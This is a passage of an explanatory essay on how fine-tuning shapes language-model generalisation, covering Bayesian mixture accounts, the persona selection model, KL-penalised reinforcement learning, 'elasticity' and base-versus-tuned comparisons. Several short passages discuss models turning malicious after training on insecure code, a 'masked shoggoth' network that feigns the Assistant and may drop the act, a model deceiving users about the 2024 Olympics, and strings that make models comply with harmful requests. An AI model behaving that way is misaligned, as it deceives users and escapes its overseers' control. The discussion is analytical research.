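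For a single small training step, calculus gives the spread directly. Suppose the network trains on response $y$ in context $x$, with learning rate $\eta$ and weights $\theta$. The log-probability of some output $y'$ in another context $x'$ then changes by about

$$\Delta \log p(y' \mid x') \approx \eta \, \nabla_\theta \log p(y' \mid x') \cdot \nabla_\theta \log p(y \mid x)$$

The dot product is large when both outputs depend on the same weights in the same way. If it is zero for every $y'$, the model keeps its base-model predictions in the new context, which is reversion. If it is large for outputs that a good assistant would give in $x'$, the result is carry-over. If training raises the probability of the same apology in every context, the result is a default answer. Any of the three can happen in a neural network because it shares its weights across contexts. A lookup table with a separate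 entry for each context would always revert.

How far a trained behaviour spreads depends partly on which weights change, as well as on the training data. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) fine-tuned models to adopt an undesirable persona on questions from one domain, and measured how often the persona appeared there and in other domains. The two rates often followed a straight line once each was converted to a score on the normal distribution. For an unsafe persona, updating only three consecutive layers gave a steeper line when those layers were early in the model than when they were late.

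### Text as a mixture of kinds of document

One way to predict how a language model generalises is to ask what an ideal predictor of its corpus would do. A corpus contains many kinds of document by many kinds of author. If $z$ stands for the kind of document or author behind a text, the ideal prediction is

$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_z p(z \mid x)\, p(y \mid x, z)$$

The first factor is the probability that the text so far comes from kind $z$, and the second is the probability of the continuation in text of that kind. By Bayes' rule, the first factor is proportional to how common $z$ is in the corpus times the probability of the text so far given $z$.

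*An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) uses this formula to explain why a base model can pick up a task from a few examples in its prompt. After "Albert Einstein was German" and "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", GPT-3 continues "Marie Curie was" with "Polish". The prompt is improbable under every kind of document, because no ordinary biography jumps between people like this. However, it is much less improbable under short biographies than under most other kinds, and only this relative difference matters in Bayes' rule. If each example favours the right kind of document over a rival by a factor of 1.65, ten examples favour it by a factor of about 150.

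Xie and colleagues proved that the right kind of document comes to dominate the model's predictions as examples accumulate, provided each example adds more information about $z$ than the unnatural joins between examples remove. They trained small networks on synthetic text with this structure, and the networks learned from examples in the prompt as predicted. Removing the hidden document kinds from the data showed that this ability largely depended on them.

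The theorem assumes that the network matches the pretraining distribution exactly and that the corpus contains the prompt's true kind. If no kind fits, Bayes' rule still shifts weight to the closest one, with no guarantee that its continuation will be sensible. In the experiments, larger networks also learned better from examples than smaller ones with the same pretraining loss, which the theory does not account for.

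In *Language Models as Agent Models*, Andreas (2022) treats $z$ as an author with beliefs and goals. His toy encyclopedia has three types of author in equal numbers. Type A believes one set of propositions, type B believes another, and the third type believes everything in both sets, including the contradictions. He trained a small network on 10,000 articles without author labels. Of the articles it then generated, 31% were consistent with a type A author and 33% with type B, while 36% could only have come from the third type. After five propositions, a simple classifier could identify the author's type from the network's internal state with 98% accuracy.

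When Andreas set the network's starting state to the average state for type A articles, 89% of its output was type A. Post-training may do something similar to a language model by selecting one author from the many it can imitate. Without this step, the network doesn't start out imitating any particular author. Each sampled token narrows down who could be writing, and later tokens have to be consistent with that narrower set.

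### How much strange text outweighs the template

For a tuned model, the main rivals are an assistant dialogue and some other kind of document. Suppose the chat template gives odds of a million to one for the dialogue, and each odd token after it is half as probable in a dialogue as in the rival document (the numbers are invented). After $n$ odd tokens, the odds are $10^6/2^n$:

| Odd tokens | Odds for a dialogue | Probability of a dialogue |
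|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000,000 to 1 | 99.9999% |
| 10 | 977 to 1 | 99.9% |
| 15 | 31 to 1 | 97% |
| 20 | 0.95 to 1 | 49% |
| 25 | 0.03 to 1 | 3% |
| 30 | 0.001 to 1 | 0.1% |

The odds are even after about 20 tokens. The evidence accumulates at a constant rate, but the predicted behaviour changes suddenly, almost entirely between the 15th and 25th tokens. A single message that provides very strong evidence can have the same effect, as the "{prompt}" example showed.

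A long strange text doesn't necessarily make the assistant dialogue unlikely, though. In the formula, a token changes the odds only if the two hypotheses give it different probabilities, given everything before it. The first line of an eighteenth-century ship's log is surprising in a chat. After a page of it, the predictions for the next word are nearly the same whether a user pasted the log into a chat or an archive reprinted it, so the odds barely change. A model fine-tuned on many conversations with pasted documents should therefore keep favoring the assistant dialogue much longer than one fine-tuned on short questions.

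The mixture formula allows all three competing predictions. The model reverts when the weight moves to another kind of document. If the dialogue keeps its weight, the output depends on what the network predicts an assistant would write there, which could be a fitting response or a stock apology. Predicting which one occurs would require knowing the odds that fine-tuning gives to the template, and nobody seems to have measured them in a commercial assistant.

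Some indirect evidence suggests that tuned models update in this way. *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (2026) reports that a model given a plain prompt at first predicts text written in another role poorly, then predicts it better as it reads more. The paper interprets this as a shift of probability from the Assistant to the role, but calls the interpretation speculative. The improvement is weak evidence on its own, because almost any text becomes easier to predict as it goes on.

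The formula describes a model's behaviour, not the mechanism that produces it. *R²A* (2026) makes this point while using the same decomposition to study models that are told to play a role.

### The persona selection model

Marks and colleagues apply the mixture idea to characters in their persona selection model, crediting Andreas and janus, the pseudonymous author of the essay *Simulators* (2022), among others. They claim that the network learns in pretraining to simulate many personas, including real people, fictional characters and AI systems. They also claim that post-training then refines its model of one persona, the Assistant, and that most of what users see follows from that character's traits.

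This theory predicts that, even outside the training examples, the Assistant will become more like the sort of character who would give the training responses to the training requests. For example, a model trained to slip security holes into code without being asked should become more malicious on other subjects. If the training requests explicitly ask for insecure code, the same responses are merely obedient, and the model shouldn't become malicious.

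Under the rule, behaviour learned in fine-tuning is likely to carry over to new topics within a dialogue, because a character keeps its traits when the topic changes. Outside a dialogue, there is no Assistant to simulate, so the model should write roughly what its base model would, as Opus 4.6 did with the cat request.

A stronger version, which Marks and colleagues call "fine-tuning = conditioning", treats each training example as a piece of evidence about $z$:

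$$p_{\text{tuned}}(z) \propto p_{\text{base}}(z) \prod_i p(y_i \mid x_i, z)$$

Suppose the base model assigns a 1% probability to the responder being a saboteur and 99% to the responder being an honest expert, and a saboteur is 50 times as likely to give a certain wrong medical answer. One such answer in the fine-tuning data raises the saboteur's probability to 34%, and a second raises it to 96%. In this example, fine-tuning changes only the probabilities of the two hypotheses. It doesn't change what the model learned in pretraining about how a saboteur or an expert would continue any given text, so the tuned model can only do things that some character in the base model would do.

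Marks and colleagues think this goes somewhat too far. Sonnet 4.5 assigned a higher probability to a coin landing heads when heads led to a task that the Assistant likes, which a pure predictor would have no reason to do. Tuned models also have a few internal features that their base models lack. Post-training may also teach abilities as well as select them, though the evidence they cite for this is mixed. One 2025 study found that models had difficulty learning new encryption schemes that were rare in pretraining data, while another found that small models fine-tuned on hard chess puzzles seemed to gain the ability to solve them from scratch.

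The coin flip doesn't refute every form of conditioning, since fine-tuning might have raised the weight of a hypothesis in which events turn out the way the Assistant prefers. But if researchers can add hypotheses after seeing a result, they can make the account fit nearly any outcome.

Gradient descent also departs from Bayes' rule because a second pass over the data changes the weights again, whereas a Bayesian would learn nothing new from an exact copy of an example. *Story Imprinting* (2026) raises another difficulty for the Bayesian account. It fine-tuned a model only on third-person stories about human characters, and traits from the stories carried over to the Assistant, although the stories gave no direct evidence about what kind of character the Assistant is. Weights shared between characters would explain this more naturally than an update about the Assistant's identity.

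### Whether anything lies behind the Assistant

Marks and colleagues leave open how much of a tuned model's behaviour the Assistant accounts for. They describe a range of views, and these differ most in what they imply for very unfamiliar contexts:

| View | Where goals come from | Very unfamiliar contexts |
|---|---|---|
| Masked shoggoth, named after a fictional monster | The network itself, which plays the Assistant for its own ends | The network may drop the act and pursue those ends |
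| Router | A simple learned mechanism that chooses which persona to simulate | The choice may be poor, but the text still sounds like some persona |
| Operating system | Only the simulated characters | Plausible text of whatever kind the context suggests |

One example given for the router view is a model trained to answer knowledgeably but to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. The model could learn to simulate Alice, who knows about events up to 2025 and lies about the games. Or it could simulate Alice on most questions and switch to Bob, whose knowledge ends in 2020, when the games come up. In the second case, which is the one the router view describes, the system deceives the user although neither character lies. Asking about an event from 2022 straight after the Olympics question would probably distinguish the two cases, because Bob wouldn't know about that event either.

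Marks and colleagues give two main reasons to expect the Assistant character to explain most of a model's behaviour. The first is that post-training may add little that is fundamentally new. The second is that simulating a character is an easy way to fit the post-training data, which consist of dialogues where the Assistant behaves as a helpful person might. They expect gradient descent to adapt the network's existing abilities before building new ones, much as evolution turned one forelimb into wings, flippers and hands.

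However, reinforcement learning can produce goal-directed behaviour without human examples to imitate. Networks that started from random weights learned to play chess and Go at a superhuman level this way. Marks and colleagues accept that much larger post-training runs could make models less persona-like. They did not notice the persona model getting worse at predicting behaviour during 2025, when such runs grew considerably, but this is an impression they did not test by measurement.

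The larger problem is that the persona model is easy to fit to results after the fact. If training on insecure code had left models harmless elsewhere, the persona model could have explained that too, because most insecure code online probably comes from careless programmers who mean no harm. Marks and colleagues also set aside some awkward cases as failures of execution. They attribute odd arithmetic mistakes to the network's limited ability to portray a competent Assistant, and they think the meaningless strings of text that make a model comply with harmful requests exploit bugs in the network. Both explanations are reasonable, but we would especially like the theory to predict how models respond to strange inputs, and there it can explain a surprising output as coming from either the character or a bug.

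### Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty

Another argument for reversion comes from the mathematics of reinforcement learning. Developers often reward good responses and subtract a penalty for moving away from a reference model, measured by KL divergence. If the reference is the base model, the training objective for one prompt $x$ is

$$J(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\, r(x,y) - \beta \sum_y \pi(y \mid x) \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)}$$

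Here $\pi$ is the model in training, $r$ is the reward, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Writing $r$ as $\beta \log e^{r/\beta}$ lets us combine the two sums into one:

$$J(\pi) = \beta \log Z - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*), \qquad \pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z}$$

The constant $Z$ makes the probabilities sum to one. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are equal, so $\pi^*$ is the unique optimum. The formula for $\pi^*$ has the form of Bayes' rule, with the base model as the prior and the exponentiated reward as the likelihood. This is part of the appeal of treating post-training as conditioning.

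Suppose a base model responds to a quiz question with the answer 20% of the time and with another question 80% of the time. The answer earns a reward of 1, another question earns 0, and the penalty weight is $\beta = 0.5$. The factor $e^{1/0.5}$ is 7.39, so the optimum gives the answer a probability of $0.2 \times 7.39 / (0.2 \times 7.39 + 0.8)$, or 65%. This scores 0.41 on the objective. Keeping the base model scores 0.20, and always giving the answer scores 0.195 because the penalty cancels most of the reward. With a weaker penalty of $\beta = 0.1$, the optimum gives the answer 99.98% of the time.

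If both responses earn the same reward, the exponential factors cancel and the optimum is the base model's 20% and 80%. This result applies only to prompts that training samples, because the full objective averages $J$ over those prompts. For any other prompt, the developer computes neither a reward nor a penalty, so every possible output distribution leaves the objective unchanged. The formula therefore gives no prediction for such prompts, not even that the tuned model will revert to the base model's probabilities.

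A tuned model might still stay near its base on prompts that fine-tuning never covered, because the penalty keeps its changes small on the sampled prompts and small changes may have small side effects. Whether they do depends on how networks generalise, and that needs separate evidence. A developer who wanted to guarantee that the model reverts to its base on unfamiliar documents could apply the penalty to those documents too. OpenAI did something similar for InstructGPT by mixing ordinary pretraining text into the reinforcement learning.

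The reference model is also often a fine-tuned model rather than the base model. In the InstructGPT method, it is the instruction-tuned model, so with equal rewards the trained model would behave like that one, which may already behave like an assistant.

### Elasticity

*Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2024) proposes elasticity as a reason why pretraining might continue to influence a model even as a developer keeps training it. An elastic model tends to keep its pretrained distribution (resistance), and after fine-tuning it quickly returns toward that distribution when trained further (rebound).

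Their theory treats a language model as a program for compressing data. A token predicted with probability $p$ takes $-\log_2 p$ bits to store, so a lower training loss means better compression. Let $D_1$ be the pretraining data, $D_2$ the much smaller fine-tuning data and $D_3$ a still smaller amount of later data. Let $\gamma_1$ and $\gamma_2$ measure how well the model compresses the first two. With $k = |D_1|/|D_2|$ very large and $l = |D_3|/|D_2|$ very small, the theorem states

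$$\frac{d\gamma_2}{dl} = \Theta\!\left(k\, \frac{d\gamma_1}{dl}\right)$$

As the later data grow, the model's fit to the fine-tuning data changes about $k$ times as fast as its fit to the pretraining data, up to a constant factor. For Olmo 3's Instruct fine-tuning, $k$ would be about 1,700. Ji and colleagues compare the difference in rates to two springs in series, where the softer one stretches more.

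The proof assumes that the model compresses all three datasets jointly, each in proportion to its size, and that the datasets are independent. It also assumes that text probabilities in each dataset follow a Pareto distribution with the same parameters, so that a few texts are far more probable than the rest. Ji and colleagues name the choice of distribution as the theory's main limitation.

The direction of the effect is less secure than its size. Ji and colleagues define $\gamma$ as a constant minus the compressed length per token, which makes a larger $\gamma$ better. They then describe a smaller value as better, and interpret an increase in both quantities as a loss of fit. For the large dataset, the proof also drops a term as large as the one it keeps. Let $X$ be a text's probability relative to an even spread over all texts, so that its average is one. With the dropped term restored,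 the paper's definitions give

$$\frac{d\gamma_1}{dl} \approx -\frac{C}{k^2}, \qquad \frac{d\gamma_2}{dl} \approx \frac{C}{k}, \qquad C = \mathbb{E}\!\left[\frac{1}{X}\right] - 1 > 0$$

The factor of $k$ remains, but the fit to the fine-tuning data now improves, because training on unrelated later data shifts some probability to texts that were rare in pretraining, and some of those texts are in the fine-tuning set. The theorem therefore doesn't establish that fine-tuned behaviour is lost first, and support for that claim has to come from experiments.

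### The resistance and rebound experiments

To test resistance, Ji and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 and Llama 3 base models and saved a checkpoint after each third of the data. They collected each checkpoint's responses to new prompts, then trained the checkpoints on each other's responses. Training later checkpoints on earlier ones' responses gave a lower loss than the reverse in all 27 comparisons, across three models and three datasets. The gap ranged from substantial for Llama 3 8B on Alpaca, a set of general instructions (0.227 against 0.323), to negligible for Llama 2 7B on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions (0.1719 against 0.1721).

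A lower loss in backward training does not necessarily mean that the model returns more easily to an earlier state. The loss on a set of responses is the unpredictability of the responses plus how far the model is from the one that wrote them. If early checkpoints write more predictable text, backward training has a lower loss even without elasticity. Subtracting each checkpoint's loss on its own responses would remove this problem. Every comparison is also between two partly fine-tuned checkpoints, so none measures a return to the base model itself.

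To test for rebound, the team fine-tuned Llama 2 7B and Gemma 2B on 1,000 to 10,000 examples of one kind, either positive film reviews or safe responses, and then on 100 to 2,000 examples of the opposite kind. Models with more of the first training scored higher at the start, but their scores fell faster and levelled off lower than those of models with less. The effect grew with model size in Qwen models from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, and with the amount of pretraining in TinyLlama checkpoints. It also appeared when the team trained on the negative reviews first.

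A model that starts with a higher score has further to fall, which could explain why its score drops faster but not why it ends lower. However, training on negative reviews itself makes the model more likely to write negative reviews, and a sentiment or safety score doesn't show whether a drop comes from this effect or from a return to the pretrained distribution.

Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, measured the distance directly. They fine-tuned two finished assistants on 3,000 harmless examples from Dolly, an instruction dataset, choosing the examples by how large a change in the weights each one called for. They then computed the KL divergence of the result from the pretrained model and from the original assistant:

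| Model | Examples chosen | From pretrained model | From original assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Largest changes | 0.14 | 0.25 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Random | 0.15 | 0.23 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Moderate changes | 0.18 | 0.17 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Largest changes | 0.51 | 0.14 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Random | 0.55 | 0.11 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Moderate changes | 0.68 | 0.06 |

Training on the examples that called for the largest changes left both models closer to the pretrained model and further from the assistant. This is better evidence of a return to pretrained behavior than a sentiment score is, although the Llama model still stayed much closer to the assistant. But elasticity may not be the cause. Bach and colleagues found that these examples were mostly short-answer tasks, where the assistant would have written at length. Short answers may be more typical of a pretrained model, so training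 on them would move any assistant toward one.

Bach and colleagues compared the examples' gradients with the direction from the assistant's weights back to the pretrained weights. The gradients of high-gradient examples aligned with that direction only slightly more than those of moderate-gradient examples, and the difference appeared in parts of the last layer but not in the middle layers. They call this support preliminary.

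### Why elasticity does not cover unusual prompts

The theorem and experiments on elasticity concern further training, and a prompt doesn't change the weights. They therefore don't directly explain why a tuned model continues an odd prompt as a base model would, although elasticity is sometimes taken to explain this. The theorem also compares average fit over whole datasets, so it makes no prediction about any particular context.

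Its central assumption could yield such a prediction. A network that had compressed both datasets jointly would treat each context as coming from one or the other, with prior odds of about $k$ to 1 in favor of pretraining. For Olmo 3's Instruct fine-tuning, a context would have to be over 1,700 times as probable in the fine-tuning data as in the pretraining corpus before the assistant's response became the more likely continuation. Chat markers that never occur in the corpus would easily pass that threshold. A bare LaTeX paragraph would not, so this version of the mixture account, which adds a number for the prior odds, predicts that the model would revert to pretraining behavior there.

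Developers pretrain a model and then fine-tune it, rather than training it on both datasets at once, so the sizes of the datasets don't determine the odds. Researchers would have to estimate the odds from what base and tuned models write in the same contexts.

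## Comparing the outputs of base and tuned models

Many developers of open models publish both a base model and the tuned model they made from it, so anyone can give the two the same text and compare the probabilities they assign to the next token. The result depends heavily on who wrote the text. The probabilities are mostly similar on the tuned model's own answers, but the tuned model usually predicts web pages and people's responses in psychology experiments worse than its base does.

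### Ranking a tuned model's words in its base model

Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, developed a simple way to make the comparison:

1. Give the tuned model a request and let it write a whole answer, always taking its most probable token.
2. Cut the answer off before each token in turn, and give the base model the request and the answer so far.
3. Sort the base model's vocabulary by probability and find the rank of the token that the tuned model chose.
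4. Call the position unshifted if that rank is first, marginal if it is second or third, and shifted if it is lower.

Token distribution shift is the change in next-token probabilities from the base to the tuned model. One example from Lin and colleagues is the question of which dog breed is the smallest. The table shows a simplified answer, with words in place of tokens. The ranks are invented but follow the pattern the team reports.

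| Next word in the tuned model's answer | Base model's first choice there | Rank of the answer's word | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thank | What | 40 | Shifted |
| you | you | 1 | Unshifted |
| for | for | 1 | Unshifted |
| asking | your | 3 | Marginal |
| ! | . | 2 | Marginal |
| The | I | 4 | Shifted |
| smallest | smallest | 1 | Unshifted |
| breed | dog | 2 | Marginal |
| is | is | 1 | Unshifted |
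| the | the | 1 | Unshifted |
| Chihuahua | Chihuahua | 1 | Unshifted |

Tuning adds politeness to a fact the base model had already learned. In the real example, the breed's name and details such as its weight were mostly at unshifted positions, and the base model could complete the answer fluently once given "Thank you for asking! The".

Across 1,000 requests, the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model and its chat version ranked the same token first at 77.7% of positions. Another 14.5% of positions were marginal, and the remaining 7.8% were shifted. Lin and colleagues also compared Llama 2 with Vicuna, another assistant built on it, and the Mistral base model with Mistral-Instruct. They report that 5% to 7% of positions were shifted in all three pairs, slightly below the 7.8% calculated from their Llama 2 averages.

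The shifted tokens were much the same in each pair of models. Many open an answer or a list ("Thank", "Hello", "Here"), and others introduce a caution or a refusal ("However", "cannot", "sorry"). Another, "Rem", is the first piece of "Remember", which often begins a closing reminder.

The two models also agreed more as the answer went on. The KL divergence between them fell, and soon after the fifth token the tuned model's chosen token ranked on average within the base model's top five. This is only weak evidence for the mixture account, because almost any text becomes easier to predict as it goes on.

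The 77.7% figure makes the two models look more alike than they are. Tokens are often pieces of words, and after the first piece of "Chihuahua" almost any language model would supply the rest. The ranking also doesn't reflect how confident each model is. If the base model gives its first choice a probability of 0.3 and the tuned model gives the same token 0.99, the position still counts as unshifted. Scoring the same answers with an unrelated base model would help show how much of the agreement is specific to these two models.

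### Disagreement where the base model is unsure

In *NUDGING*, Fei, Razeghi and Singh (2024) tested whether the base model's probabilities could predict where the tuned model would differ. They compared the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model with its chat version on school mathematics problems. When the base model's most likely token had a probability below 0.1, the chat model's most likely token was different more than 90% of the time.

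That number doesn't show that tuning pushed the choice in any particular direction. If a model's first choice has a probability below 0.1, a random sample from the same model would also differ from it more than 90% of the time.

A stricter and more informative test is whether the tuned model's token falls outside the base model's top three. Positions where the base model's most likely token had a probability below 0.5 made up only 11% of the total but included over 80% of these larger disagreements. Tuned models of different sizes also tended to favor similar tokens at these positions, though the amount of agreement varied a lot between model families. On the mathematics problems, the 70-billion-parameter chat model's most likely token was among the 7-billion-parameter chat model's top three at 82.6% of these positions, compared with only 38.0% for the OLMo family.

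Tuning seems to matter most where the text could reasonably continue in several ways. The start of a reply is the clearest case, because a base model divides its probability among many continuations, such as another question, a bare answer or a forum user's complaint.

### LIMA and the superficial alignment hypothesis

Lin and colleagues present their results as direct evidence for the superficial alignment hypothesis, the claim that fine-tuning mainly selects a format for what the model learned in pretraining. Zhou and colleagues proposed the hypothesis in *LIMA* (2023), where they made a good assistant by fine-tuning a 65-billion-parameter model on only 1,000 examples. Other researchers have since taught base models to follow instructions by fine-tuning them on responses alone.

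If fine-tuning mostly selects a format, a prompt should be able to do much of the same work. Lin and colleagues tested this with a prompt of 1,011 tokens, which describes a helpful assistant and gives three sample answers in a polite, well-organised style. GPT-4 and ChatGPT graded the responses from 1 to 5 on qualities such as helpfulness, accuracy and safety:

| Base model | Base model with the prompt | Tuned version |
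|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 4.33 | 4.47 |
| Mistral 7B | 4.63 | 4.44 |
| Llama 2 70B | 4.74 | 4.67 |

With a plain template and no sample answers, Llama 2 7B scored 2.90. Three examples contain very little of the knowledge needed for 1,000 varied requests, so the model must have learned nearly all of that knowledge in pretraining. However, a polished style raises these grades, and the prompt was written to produce that style. Lin and colleagues add that fine-tuning may still be necessary for coding, mathematics and agents.

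Raghavendra and colleagues (2024) object that if the abilities were already in the base model, a few examples should bring its performance close to the maximum. They found that many tasks required significant fine-tuning to reach that level, and concluded that the hypothesis is incomplete.

Fine-tuning can also harm performance. Lin and colleagues cite earlier work in which a 13-billion-parameter Llama model's score on a set of hard reasoning tasks fell from 36.9 to 2.8 after training on one instruction dataset. They also found that Mistral-Instruct wrote that Facebook had not changed its name, whereas the base model with the prompt gave the new name. Both results go beyond a change of format, but neither proves that the knowledge was gone, because a model may retain knowledge and fail to use it.

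### Superficiality as program length

Part of this dispute is about words, since "knowledge" and "format" have no exact meaning here. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, replace them with a quantity. Let $\theta$ be a model's weights and $T_\delta$ the problem of scoring at least $\delta$ on task $T$. The complexity of the problem given the model is the length of the shortest program that solves it with access to those weights:

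$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_P \{\,\mathrm{len}(P) : \mathrm{score}_T(P_\theta) \ge \delta\,\}$$

In these terms, the hypothesis claims that many useful tasks need a very long program without the model and a short one with it.

No method can compute the shortest program in every case, so the team looked for short ones that work. Some contain a prompt, some contain fine-tuning examples, and others contain a small set of extra weights. The programs store their prompts and examples compressed with the model itself, so text to which the model assigns high probability takes up little space.

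The programs were very short. A 4,358-bit (545-byte) program raised the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 to 72.2% on GSM8K, the school mathematics test. Without adaptation, none of the three models in the study exceeded 29.6%. For the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3, a 3,992-bit program raised a standard score for English-to-French translation from 22.6 to 34.4. The best instruction-following scores required longer programs, of slightly over 10 million bits (1.25 megabytes). The models came from the end of the first training stage, before midtraining, so Olmo 3's midtraining conversations can't explain these results.

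This also answers part of Raghavendra's objection. A small program can give a good score even if the last few points require far more information, which is why the definition leaves the target $\delta$ open. The 32-billion-parameter model reached 78.4% with about 151 kilobytes, and much larger programs improved the score only a little.

Post-training greatly shortened the programs needed to reach the best GSM8K score. The pretrained 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 needed about 5 million bits, whereas the post-trained model gained little from programs longer than about 10,000 bits. Post-training also raised the best score, from 58.4% to 82.8% for SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter open model. No program the team found raised the pretrained model's score above 58.4%, which is some evidence against the idea that post-training only uncovers existing abilities. But a better program may exist, and post-training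 had included the GSM8K training data.

Program length measures how much information an adaptation takes, not how much it changes the output. The instruction "Answer in French" is very short but changes nearly every word. So the hypothesis could be right about where abilities come from even if a tuned model writes very different text from its base.

### Supervised and reinforcement training

Vicuna and Mistral-Instruct had only instruction fine-tuning, while Llama 2's chat version also had reinforcement learning. All three had similar shares of shifted tokens, so the ranking method gives little sign that the type of post-training matters. Other measurements do. Zhang, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *The Imitation Game*, trained the same models by each method on problems from Codeforces, a programming contest site, and tested them on other subjects:

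| Model | Test average | Before | After supervised training | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | General reasoning | 58.9 | 45.1 | 56.5 |
| Qwen3-4B | Mathematics | 64.2 | 43.4 | 65.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | General reasoning | 60.2 | 41.7 | 58.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | Mathematics | 66.7 | 45.0 | 67.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B | General reasoning | 47.6 | 41.9 | 47.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B | Mathematics | 54.5 | 47.5 | 58.2 |

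Supervised training did far more damage than reinforcement learning outside the subject being trained. This is likely because supervised training raises the probability of text that someone else wrote, even if the model had given that text a very low probability. Reinforcement learning uses answers the model itself produced, so it tends to change the model's behavior less.

Supervised training isn't always harmful, though. When Zhang and colleagues rewrote the contest problems as everyday stories with worked reasoning, both methods improved the averages on general reasoning and mathematics. The comparison is limited as evidence about base models because the DeepSeek model had already been fine-tuned and benchmark scores can't show which tokens changed. Identical scores also appear elsewhere in the paper under the names of two rival methods, so it isn't entirely clear what some of these runs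 were.

### Predicting text that people wrote

The comparisons so far used the base model to score the tuned model's answers. In *Predicting vs. Acting*, Li, Shi and colleagues (2024) instead had both models score text from other sources. They used perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token. A perplexity of 8 means that, on average, the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens.

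In tests of Llama 2 and OLMo, the versions trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback had consistently higher perplexity than the base models on nine collections of text. These included web pages, Wikipedia, scientific papers, recent BBC news stories and conversations with assistants. The tuned models' perplexity was higher even on the assistant conversations, which resemble what they were trained to produce.

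Li and colleagues then trained both kinds of model further on text from the same collections, but the tuned models still did worse than the base models. The team concludes only that recovering the lost prediction ability isn't trivial. The experiment supports little more than that, because more training might close the gap. Nasr and colleagues' experiments with GPT-3.5 also suggest that a little fine-tuning can bring back at least some text completion.

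If a tuned model fully reverted to its base on an ordinary web page, the two would have the same perplexity there, but for these models, at least, they did not. This is consistent with Marks and colleagues' impression that tuned models' completions outside a dialogue look very similar to base-model text, because a few bad predictions can raise the perplexity of a whole document. Suppose the tuned model matches its base at 49 positions out of 50, and at the other gives the right token a thousandth of the probability the base model does. The average loss rises by $\ln(1000)/50 = 0.14$, and perplexity rises by about 15%. A reader comparing samples could easily miss such a difference.

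### Predicting people's choices

*Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026) found a similar loss in newer models. The team collected transcripts of psychology experiments with 208,021 participants and almost 26 million responses. In one experiment, people saw letter strings such as "seaplane" and "westscheme" and pressed one key for a real English word and another for a made-up one. The team gave each model the instructions and the session so far, and measured the probability it assigned to the participant's next response.

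Base models from the Qwen3, Llama 3 and Olmo 3 families beat their tuned versions in almost every direct comparison. The average difference was small, at 0.11 standard deviations for instruction-tuned models and 0.14 for reasoning models. It was largest in experiments on language and reasoning. Binz and colleagues suggest that base models pick up the shortcuts and biases in people's reasoning from their writing, and that post-training then replaces these with correct answers.

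Post-training changed some of the models' most probable responses as well as their confidence. The tuned models in the study guessed a person's choice correctly less often than their base models did, and overconfidence alone could not cause this because it leaves the most probable response unchanged.

The gap has grown over time. In the Qwen family, it rose from 0.02 standard deviations in Qwen2 to 0.04 in Qwen2.5, 0.13 in Qwen3 and 0.16 in Qwen3.5, while the base models kept getting better at predicting people. Adding a participant's age, nationality and other details to the prompt made almost no difference.

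Further training doesn't always make a model less human-like. Centaur, a model fine-tuned on transcripts from some of these experiments, improved by 0.28 standard deviations on experiments outside its training data. Whether a model loses human-like behavior therefore depends on what its developers train it to do, and most developers train models to be good assistants rather than to make human mistakes.

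### Where uniform answers come from

Tuned models also give much the same answer when asked the same thing repeatedly. Li and colleagues sampled 100 continuations for each of 80 prompts. In the tuned model's output, the most common run of ten words or word pieces appeared in 60% of the continuations on average. Some runs recurred in the same order in many answers, like an outline, with freer text between them. The base model's continuations had no such shared structure, even when the researchers restricted its sampling so that its output was about as varied overall as the tuned model's.

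Some of the variety lost in tuning may not matter much. Lake, Choi and Durrett found in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* that tuning removes irrelevant and unhelpful responses and favours longer answers, each of which covers what several base-model answers would contain. For example, a hundred answers that each list five renewable energy sources will resemble each other more than a hundred that each discuss one, but someone who reads only one answer will learn about more sources from a list.

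Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, investigated at which stage of training a model's answers become uniform. They asked Tülu 3 and Olmo 3 models 100 open-ended questions, 50 times each, and measured how similar the answers were in meaning. After instruction fine-tuning, the answers to most questions were already very similar, and the later stages made them only slightly more similar.

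To test whether the fine-tuning data were responsible, the team fine-tuned the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 base model on 950 LIMA examples and 30 metaphors. None of the metaphors concerned the five test topics (time, nostalgia, doubt, language and hope). For most of these topics, the model still tended to repeat a single image. For time, that image was a river, although no river appeared in the 30 metaphors.

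The researchers then added one metaphor for each test topic to the training data. When the metaphor used the model's most common image for that topic, that image appeared in 48% to 92% of the new answers. When it used the sixth most common image, that image appeared in 1% to 12%. Food images had no effect. After training on a metaphor that compared time to a sandwich, the model still wrote about a river in 48% of its answers.

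Experiments by Fortier and colleagues suggest that a model needs several fine-tuning examples to learn a new preference, but one or none to express a preference it already has. Their model learned an implausible image for time when its metaphor appeared five to seven times in the data, so their earlier conclusion that fine-tuning can amplify a preference but not introduce one is too strong.

Fortier and colleagues also report that base models converge on favourite answers to some prompts. The preferences therefore seem to exist before fine-tuning, but they needn't come from human writing. Llama 3.1 dates from 2024, so chatbots may well have written much of the river imagery in its corpus. The team's early analysis suggests that how often an image occurs in the corpus isn't enough to predict whether the model will prefer it.

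### How both sets of results can be true

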